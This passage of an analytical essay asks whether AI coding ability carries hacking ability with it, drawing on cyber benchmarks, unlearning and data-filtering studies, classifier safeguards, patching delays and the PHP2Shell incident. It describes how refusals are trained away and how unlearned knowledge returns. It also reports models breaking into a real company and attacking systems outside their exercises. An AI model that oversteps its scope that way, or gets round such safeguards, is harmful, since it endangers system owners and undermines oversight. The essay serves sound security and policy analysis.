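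Epoch AI found a small sign that these abilities rise together partly because of what developers choose to work on. A general component accounted for about half the variation in its benchmark data. The next component, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Coding and mathematics can evidently improve separately to some extent when a developer concentrates on one of them, so perhaps coding and hacking can too.

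A better test would start with two identical copies of a model and give one of them a lot of coding practice without any security tasks. If only that copy became a better hacker, the coding practice would be the obvious cause. Some recent experiments come fairly close to this.

### Coding practice that did not transfer

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that skill at fixing software does not transfer to security. The researchers' main aim was to train open models to solve capture-the-flag exercises. Working copies of these exercises are often hard to get after a competition ends, so they used 6,188 write-ups in which human players explained their solutions. One copy of a language model played the competitor, and another played the computer, making up the output of each command. The second copy could read the write-up and gave small hints when the first got stuck. Filtering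 left 9,464 records of successful attempts as training data.

They trained several models on these records and tested them on 323 exercises of high-school, university and professional difficulty. One of the models was SWE-agent-LM, which other researchers had already trained to do software engineering. The table shows the share of exercises solved by the versions with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

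| Model | Before cyber training | After cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (general) | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM (software engineering) | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 (general) | 22.0% | 33.4% |

Before the cyber training, the software engineering model solved about half as many exercises as a related general model. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM solved none. These results would be surprising if coding and hacking were the same skill.

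But it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. SWE-agent-LM started from a version of Qwen2.5 that already specialised in code, so it differed from the general model even before its software engineering training. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the smaller version had basic trouble following instructions, which they put down to overfitting, or adapting too closely to its software engineering tasks. The scores suggest that the larger version may have had a similar problem. It solved 34 fewer exercises than the general model, and 31 of those were in the high-school set. After the cyber training, the two models solved the same number of high-school exercises. A model that lacked the underlying ability would probably not have caught up so easily.

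Narrow training may not even transfer to other kinds of coding. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that a high score on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can resolve reported problems in software, is not enough to show broad coding ability. If SWE-agent-LM mainly learned to do well on such tasks, its poor hacking is weak evidence of how well a model that is good at programming in general would hack.

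Cyber-Zero's largest model solved 17.5 percent of Cybench, the professional-level set, but Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview has since essentially reached the top of that benchmark. Outsiders don't know how much security practice Mythos Preview had, so its score doesn't refute the claim about transfer. But it does show that the low scores of small models in 2025 can't be used to predict what a superhuman coder could do.

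*Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that separate groups of developers made by giving the same Qwen3.5 model different further training. The original model solved 19.68 percent of the university-level exercises, one of the new models solved 4.79 percent, and the other solved 23.40 percent. Because both began as the same model, neither size nor the original training can explain the difference. *Feyospace-v1* concludes that training aimed at coding does not reliably improve performance on these exercises, and that the effect depends on whether the training data teaches the necessary security reasoning.

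A model that specialises in coding can still be average at hacking. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a 32-billion-parameter model that beats open models of similar size at coding. With ten attempts at each Cybench exercise, it solved 10 of 40, while three much larger open models solved between 7 and 11. Matching them may have been an achievement for a small model, but it solved only one of Meta's twelve private exploitation exercises. Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, though.

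*TOSSS* (2026) reports mixed results on a simpler task, choosing the more secure of two pieces of code. Codestral, a small coding model from the company Mistral, scored 0.680 on C and C++ code, while the larger general model Mistral Large scored 0.480. But *TOSSS* also found that models optimised for coding were not necessarily strong at this task, so learning to write working code does not always teach a model to notice how an attacker could exploit it.

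These experiments are evidence against the view that any coding practice makes any model a better hacker. They are much weaker evidence against Anthropic's explanation, which includes reasoning and autonomy as well as code. They also support Millidge's view that the right training data can raise hacking scores quickly, since SWE-agent-LM went from far behind the general model to nearly level with it after cyber training.

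### The case for specialised security models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that general models are poorly prepared for security work and that the field needs models of its own. They built five web applications containing 118 known flaws and asked six leading general models to find them without seeing the source code. The models found only 4 to 8 percent of the flaws on their own and only 10 to 19 percent with professional security tools. Agents that followed a structured testing procedure found more than 50 percent of the flaws in each category.

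In a second test, the models could see source code and had to decide whether each function was vulnerable. The general models wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 percent of the safe functions. The researchers' specialised model, built on an 80-billion-parameter open model and trained for defensive work, wrongly flagged 9.7 percent and had the best overall score. Because it beat the leading companies' models, the result suggests that general ability isn't enough.

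However, the researchers were testing their own company's models against competitors' models. The specialist's lead was also fairly small, at 0.873 to the best general model's 0.833 on a combined measure of how many flaws a model catches and how often its warnings are right. Some of the failures were refusals. GPT-5.4 declined legitimate security work in two or three out of five runs, which is evidence about its safeguards, not its ability.

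The web application test gives less support to specialised models than Dahiya and colleagues suggest. Their structured agents could run on Claude or Gemini as well as on their own attack model, which means that much of the improvement came from the procedure. If written instructions can make a general model several times better at finding flaws, the model already had most of the ability and lacked a method. A superhuman coder could probably learn such a method from a textbook or write the scaffolding itself.

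The comparison also left out the most capable models. It included Claude Opus 4.7, which was weak at exploitation, but not Mythos Preview or any model at its level. Specialised training clearly helps, at least for smaller models, but the comparison doesn't show that the strongest general models need it to be dangerous.

### HAWK and mathematical reasoning

So far the common cause has mostly been coding or something close to it, but a discovery in July 2026 suggests that it may be broader. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of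 HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of model use.

The model also improved an attack on AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither discovery broke any system in use.

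Other models also have some of this ability. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks in breaking cryptographic schemes. Five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group.

The attack on HAWK exploited a weakness in its mathematics, whereas the FFmpeg flaw was a programming mistake. Better code could not have removed HAWK's weakness. Coding skill helps a cryptographer try out ideas and run experiments, but the main task is to notice a mathematical structure that the designers missed. This looks more like the "reasoning" part of Anthropic's explanation than the "code" part.

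It also fits Millidge's explanation less well. A program can check immediately whether an exploit has gained access to a machine, but checking a new attack on a cipher can be much harder. The Hacker News reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's results was correct. A developer could not easily use such problems for automatically scored training. Still, the model may have practised on easier ones. Cryptography puzzles are common in capture-the-flag contests, and they made up 83 of the 323 exercises in the Cyber-Zero tests.

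Those puzzles are another reason to be careful with correlations between coding and hacking. About a quarter of that hacking score depends on cryptography, so a model could raise the score by getting better at mathematics, without becoming a better programmer or learning to break into a network.

HAWK alone can't show whether mathematics or coding matters more, because Mythos Preview is excellent at both. A more informative test would compare models with similar coding scores but different mathematical ability, on both cryptography and ordinary exploits. If mathematical ability predicted success only on cryptography, coding would remain the more likely explanation for success at other kinds of hacking. If it predicted success on both, a developer could make an AI researcher a better hacker just by improving its mathematics.

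## What happens when cyber training is left out

If coding skill brings hacking skill with it, a model should get better at hacking as its coding improves, even without practice at hacking. Anthropic came close to testing this in 2026, when it tried to limit the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 and then left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI did the opposite and gave extra cyber training to general models it had already built. Because these were product releases, the models also differed in other ways, but comparing them still gives better evidence about causes than a correlation between benchmarks.

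### An attempt to hold hacking back

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after it announced Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, or lower them relative to its other abilities. If this had worked perfectly, Opus 4.7 would have been better than Opus 4.6 at programming but worse at hacking.

Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but their cyber scores were nearly the same. Both models solved 96 percent of the Cybench exercises. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 74 percent. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote a full exploit in 1.2 percent of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8 percent, a difference of one exploit in 250 trials.

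Anthropic may have kept hacking ability flat while coding improved, which would be a partial success. But the scores would look much the same if the effort had done very little, because Opus 4.6 was already near the top of Cybench and almost never wrote a working exploit. That left little room for the Cybench score to rise or for exploit skill to fall. However, Opus 4.7 gained partial control of the Firefox test program in 45.2 percent of trials, about twice Opus 4.6's 22.8 percent. Partial control is most of the way from a crash to an exploit, and the model got better at it despite Anthropic's efforts.

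Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on ExploitGym, but it often gave up early. Training against hacking could easily make a model stop sooner without removing any of its skill, and a user who kept pushing might get it to use that skill. Opus 4.7 also broke into a real company by accident, so whatever the training reduced, the model could still get into a weakly defended network.

The ideal comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without Anthropic's effort to reduce its hacking ability. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because nobody knows how much hacking scores would have risen from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without that effort.

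### Two models without cyber training

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on July 24, attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement. It also gives results for Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at hacking at the time. All the tests below ran with the safeguards off.

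| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took full control | 0 targets | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial control | 68.8% of trials | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

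The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because they belong to the same product line and neither had deliberate cyber training. Opus 5 found crashes in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8, wrote six times as many Firefox exploits, and produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the largest general gains between the two models were in agentic coding, computer use and long professional tasks. This pattern is what the transfer explanation predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn to write exploits only by practising attacks.

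General skill may fall short at turning flaws into exploits. Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, though by how much depends on the test. It produced three quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, about 60 percent as many on Firefox, and less than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz. Of the three, only OSS-Fuzz gives the model no flaw to start from, so perhaps the gap grows when a model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. But the OSS-Fuzz numbers are very small. Opus 5 had 4 successes and Mythos 5 had 13, and two equally good models would split 17 successes at least that unevenly about one time in twenty.

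The tie at finding flaws also needs some caution. Anthropic chose about 830 entry points, from 228 projects, where someone already knew an input that caused a crash. Both models found crashes in about 80 percent of these targets, so they may have run out of easy ones, and a harder set might separate them. Anthropic also treats Opus 5's high rate of partial success on Firefox as a sign that it is good at identifying vulnerabilities. This is a stretch, because the Firefox test supplies the crashes, and the model has to judge which are useful but doesn't have to find them.

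Results on ExploitGym were similar. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw but fell behind when each had six, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. On ExploitBench, Opus 5's shortfall probably came mostly from a lack of skill rather than from giving up too easily, as Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic told Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, its average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the benchmark's 16 achievements.

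### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company, in 8 of 10 attempts. Its best attempt on Doing Life, a newer range that adds antivirus software and other basic defences, reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, however, it completed fewer steps there than the two Mythos models. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range.

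The ability to move through a weakly defended network seems to have developed fully without deliberate cyber training. This makes sense if such attacks depend mostly on operating computers and recovering from errors, skills that Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep improving. It also fits Breunig's argument that training models to be persistent for ordinary customers also makes them better at breaking into systems.

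The CyScenarioBench results fit this pattern less well. It also consists of long attacks, on networks with simulated employees and monitoring that responds. Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it and not far ahead of Opus 4.8. It has only nine challenges, so a couple of them could account for much of the difference. But Mythos 5 may be better at handling defences that react, which AISI's ranges lack.

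### Other differences between the models

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes Anthropic as presenting Opus 5's weaker exploit score as a deliberate outcome of avoiding offensive training. Unless Mythos 5 had the training that Opus 5 lacked, which isn't clear, the score doesn't show that the exploits Opus 5 failed to write require cyber training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes training on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training". This description is too general to show how much security practice the training included, if any. Anthropic did say, however, that it gave the earlier Mythos Preview no explicit cyber training.

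If that account is right, the missing training can't be the only reason Opus 5 wrote full Firefox exploits in 52 percent of trials while Mythos Preview did so in 72 percent. Size is the obvious other candidate, since Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and cheaper models are usually smaller. If instead Millidge was right to suspect that Mythos Preview had a lot of practice at attacks, the missing training could explain the gap well. Anthropic can't easily hold both that Mythos-class models became good hackers without being taught and that Opus 5 is worse because it wasn't taught, unless the company changed its approach between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

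Like Mythos Preview, Opus 5 may have had some accidental practice. It was trained on text up to May 2026, by which time people had written about many of the flaws in these benchmarks. It was also trained on text generated by other models, and if any of those models were good at hacking, some of their habits may have carried over. Anthropic tested the effect of leaving out targeted practice, not knowledge of security.

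These doubts do little to weaken the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because they apply to both models. Accidental practice could explain the jump from 2 to 99 exploits only if Opus 5 had far more of it than Opus 4.8. Memorised flaws might explain some of the jump on ExploitBench and Firefox, which use published flaws, but they are a less likely explanation on OSS-Fuzz, where the model gets fully patched software and no hints.

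Opus 5 is also the closest thing so far to a small research-first profile. Anthropic considered it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, but it was plainly worse at writing exploits. So two models can be about equally good at research and still differ in this dangerous skill. However, neither model was close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and Opus 5 could still do harm, since it could take over a browser's JavaScript engine many times in a few hundred attempts.

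### Opus 5.5

The difference didn't last. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, sixty days after Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Mythos 5.1 was three weeks old, and Anthropic had reported that it was much better than Opus 5 on almost all such tests, including the four on exploits. At AI research, Opus 5.5 was level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead.

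The meaning of this result depends on whether Anthropic again left out cyber training. If it did, the lag in exploitation lasted only a couple of months, and general improvement was enough to close it. If Anthropic had trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, the result would show how quickly a developer can close the gap once it decides to, but would be little evidence about transfer. It would also show why no one should rely much on a gap that exists only because of one company's training policy.

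### Adding cyber training to a finished model

OpenAI's specialised models approach the question from the other side. If general training already supplies nearly all the hacking skill a model can have, extra cyber training should add little. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of its general model GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores for both:

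| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% |

OpenAI's results nearly mirror those for Opus 5. Cyber training made a small difference to finding and reproducing flaws but a large one to exploiting them, raising the number of exploits by about half. This supports the view that general skill provides most of a model's ability to discover flaws but only part of its ability to exploit them. The evidence is weaker because the best models had nearly reached the top score on CyberGym, which left less room for improvement. OpenAI also wanted its cyber models to refuse less, so some of the extra exploits may come from tasks that the general model could have done but declined.

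The next version benefited less, and less consistently, from cyber training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to find zero-days, chain exploits and refuse less often. The resulting model beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding serious new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a second flaw-finding test, apparently because it sometimes wrote short reports with too little detail. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, which is harder than ExploitGym, under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

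Somewhat surprisingly, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse at writing exploits than its parent model, Sol, despite special training in that skill. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber reasons at greater length, which may use up its turns. Even so, the comparison suggests that special training helps less as the general model improves. Alternatively, Sol may already have had much of the same training, leaving less to add.

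OpenAI's researchers then used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. It found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that can be combined to escape the engine's sandbox, three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel that could give an attacker extra permissions. OpenAI didn't say how many of these flaws Sol would have found with the same effort.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 specialised for cybersecurity, High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In September it released its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, and rated it Critical. Astra may have had cyber training of its own, so this comparison can't show how much general ability contributed. Still, anyone worried about dangerous hacking ability should look for it in general models as well as those with "cyber" in the name.

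GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised version of the new generation, followed on November 5. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. It had less room to improve on Astra in some areas, since Astra already averaged 100 percent on Irregular's short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap in security research" and gives equal weight to its training to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training was sensible after a summer in which several models had attacked systems outside their exercises, but it does not reduce the model's ability.

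### Taking the knowledge out

Leaving out practice is a mild measure. A developer who really wanted a model that could do research but not hack might try to remove the underlying knowledge, in one of two main ways. Data filtering deletes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never reads them. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters so that it can no longer use what it learned about the subject.

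*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of unlearning that included cybersecurity. The benchmark has several thousand multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone attack computers or make biological or chemical weapons. The paper's unlearning method scrambles a model's internal processing of text on dangerous subjects and tries to leave its processing of other text unchanged. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced accuracy on the cyber questions from about 44 percent to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

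These results don't establish a clean separation, because a test of general knowledge is a poor check on coding. The model also got worse at ordinary questions about computer security, the kind a student or a careful programmer would need to answer. And multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts about hacking, which is very different from the ability to hack.

The knowledge also tends to come back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and restored most of the lost ability by training them on just ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subjects. Ten such examples can't teach hacking or virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the models, and unlearning had mostly stopped them from using it.

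Filtering the training data holds up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with text related to biological weapons removed. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and filtering caused no observed damage to their other abilities. Filtering is presumably harder to reverse because the model has to learn the subject for the first time. But the filtered models could use the dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

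Removing hacking knowledge from a model's training data would be much harder than removing knowledge of how to grow pathogens. Few programmers need to know how to grow a pathogen, so a developer can delete that material and lose little that its customers want. But programmers have to stop their programs from writing outside their memory, and an explanation that helps them prevent this error can also help someone exploit it. A filter could remove published exploits and tutorials on getting past particular defences, which might slow a model down at exploitation, where specialised technique matters most. It could do little to stop a model from discovering flaws, because finding something like the FFmpeg flaw takes only the reasoning of a good programmer.

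Filtering would also have to remain effective while the model works as an AI researcher, reading documentation, searching the web and running experiments. If a filtered model can use dangerous information as soon as it appears in the prompt, then with a web browser it could find the missing tutorials in a few searches and use them. It would have to learn from them quickly, but developers want a researcher that learns quickly. A superhuman AI researcher would also be very good at training models. Given enough computing power, it could presumably train a hacking model, or turn a copy of itself into one, much as OpenAI did with Sol.

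Separating coding skill from the ability to write exploits may still be possible. The published experiments used small models, and a company could probably make a model considerably worse at writing exploits if it accepted somewhat worse programming. But AI developers compete most fiercely over coding, so a company that did this alone would fall behind the others.

### Blocking the ability instead

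In practice, developers mostly leave the ability in place and block its use. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model, show how much a model's abilities can differ from what its users can do with it. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of trusted partners. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra classifiers that detect work on cybersecurity and some other subjects.

Anthropic explains how the cyber classifiers work in its account of Opus 5, which uses a similar system. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If that activity looks suspicious, the detector passes the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests to Fable 5, so the two models score about the same on cyber tests. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 was better at hacking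 than any other model Anthropic had made, but someone who tested only the public product would conclude that it was a superb programmer with modest hacking skills.

Blocking can also be more selective than removal. Opus 5's classifiers let every user look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own work. They block penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. No known training method could remove the blocked skills from the model and leave the allowed ones, since the two are nearly the same. The company can also change what it blocks at any time without changing the model. Security professionals who join its verification programme, for example, can have many of the blocks lifted.

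Training builds refusals into the model itself. OpenAI measured their effect with a set of requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests. The version for approved defenders, which doesn't have the outer filters, completed 2.0 percent, so nearly all of the refusals came from the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model, completed 95.0 percent.

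Further training therefore raised the share of requests completed from almost none to almost all, but the two models scored similarly on difficult exploits, and Sol won on one of the main benchmarks. Sol could do much of this work from the start but mostly refused to. Anyone who has a model's weights can do the same kind of training, including the developer, a thief, and, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone on the internet.

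Refusal rates can also change independently of skill. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company had tested. Two months later, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on coding and computer tasks without the outer safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison. The tests were different, so the change may be smaller than the results suggest. But a low rate of harmful answers from one model doesn't guarantee a low rate from the next, which may be both more capable and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

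Blocking can still prevent a lot of harm. Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break, and most criminals will look for something easier. But who the blocks apply to matters more for the expected gap. Fable 5 also has classifiers meant to stop it from helping outsiders with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The public's use of the model is therefore restricted for both hacking and AI research. Anthropic can run the same weights without either restriction, and companies like Anthropic would be the first to use a superhuman AI researcher.

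## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A flaw is useless to an attacker once everyone has repaired it, and an AI that can find flaws can also help fix them. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If companies use superhuman AI coders on their own software, there may soon be few flaws left for any AI to attack, so perhaps the hacking skill that comes with coding skill confers little power.

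A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. AI is very good at finding flaws, but much of the delay comes after they are found.

### The race between patching and attack

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million servers and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. They check the report, write a patch to fix the flaw, make sure the patch doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Each server's owner then has to install the patch, while an attacker needs only one worthwhile server that is still unpatched.

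Large organisations have difficulty keeping every server up to date. If each of 200 servers has an independent 99 percent chance of being up to date, the probability that all of them are is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

AI speeds up some steps much more than others:

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Nearly all of it | Paying for the search |
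| Checking the report | Reproducing the flaw, spotting duplicates | Deciding which reports matter |
| Fixing the flaw | Writing and testing possible patches | Choosing between fixes that each break something |
| Installing the fix | Locating machines that need it | Scheduling downtime, replacing equipment too old to update |
| Attacking | Finding the flaw and writing the exploit | Choosing a target |

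If both sides find a flaw on the same day, attackers can use it against a given server for roughly this long:

exposure = time to check, fix and install − time to write the exploit

AI is pushing the time to write an exploit toward zero. It also speeds up defenders' work, but that work can't take less time than people and institutions need to act.

Publishing the fix starts another race, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see where to look for the flaw. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to turn flaws that were public but not yet widely patched into working exploits. A fix therefore puts people who are slow to install it in more danger than before, at least for a while.

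### The defenders' case

When researchers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people similarly feared that the tools would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. The tools did help attackers, but they are now essential to defence, through services like OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will "eventually" become essential to defence too.

They reason that defenders can use a model to fix bugs before new code ships, so attackers never get a chance to exploit them. Attackers have no equivalent advantage. But they think attackers could come out ahead in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" either way.

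The comparison with fuzzing is encouraging but not very close. A fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an exploit. The time that work took used to help defenders. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview, so that defenders could start securing the most important software before similar models became widely available.

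It certainly led to a lot of searching. Anthropic's own team had already found thousands of flaws it believed to be serious, and Epoch AI found that recorded vulnerabilities rose that spring, just after partners got the model. But that rise doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

A program may still be unsafe after a strong model has scanned it. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, had it scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026, but other researchers reported a critical flaw in August.

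The head start that Glasswing gave defenders was also short, lasting at most eight months from its launch. By the end of the year, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as the newer Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges.

### The attackers' case

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. This figure sounds worse than it is, because the search had been going on for only about a month and Anthropic was holding reports back. It paid professionals to check each report by hand so that maintainers would not receive more than they could handle.

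Still, the figure shows that the bottleneck is the people who have to act on the reports. A model can produce thousands of reports in a few weeks, and people can't work fast enough to keep up. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to relax its human checks.

Bad reports take up time too. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities but also handled over 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated earlier ones or described something the team could not reproduce. AI helps the team sort them, but "a person makes every call and works on every patch", according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

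Much equipment never gets the fix. Adrian Sanabria, who writes about security, points out that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers, storage boxes and the control pages of many office appliances. Their owners may not know PHP is there, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks. That is a reasonable guide to what to patch first, but an intruder already inside the network can reach them.

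Attackers also seem to be using AI already. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe an AI-powered tool called ARTEX played a part in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. This is only a suspicion, and even if it is correct, the attackers might have succeeded without the tool.

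In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes that window as a matter of months. Some of these companies sell both the models and the defences, so they stand to gain from the alarm, but the British government gave similar advice in December.

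The two Astra models solved Zero Energy, a simulated network whose design the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed. The centre then told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

Asking for resilience is sensible because it includes limiting the damage from a break-in and recovering afterwards. Patching alone would not be enough, because the weaknesses in a company's network often come from how the company has set it up, and no software maker can publish a fix for that. Each organisation has to find its own weaknesses. A company could easily afford to test its network by having GPT-6.2 Astra attack it, at a median cost of $168 per successful run, but it would need permission to use the model without its usual cyber safeguards.

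### The PHP emergency

PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell. In the main one, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In one common setup, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

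A PHP developer, not AI, noticed the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many extensions maintained by others. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

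On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits AI with helping Calif build its exploits. The foundation's security staff immediately made the fix their top priority and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The fix still took 71 days to release, including time to coordinate with other companies.

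AI's main contribution was to turn a theoretical worry into a proven attack, which got people to act. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. That isn't certain, because *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the fix. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

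The maintainers had arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before the public. Word leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release, and the project published the fixes the next day. By October 26, decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses. One researcher's decoys, set up to make the attack easy, recorded 35 successful break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread exploitation.

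Some attacks succeeded. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that by October 29, one security company had counted at least six, and another, Dream, had described a campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit chain as AI-assisted and the attacker as probably linked to China. So defenders prevented a mass attack, at least through October, but apparently not a careful attack on a few chosen targets.

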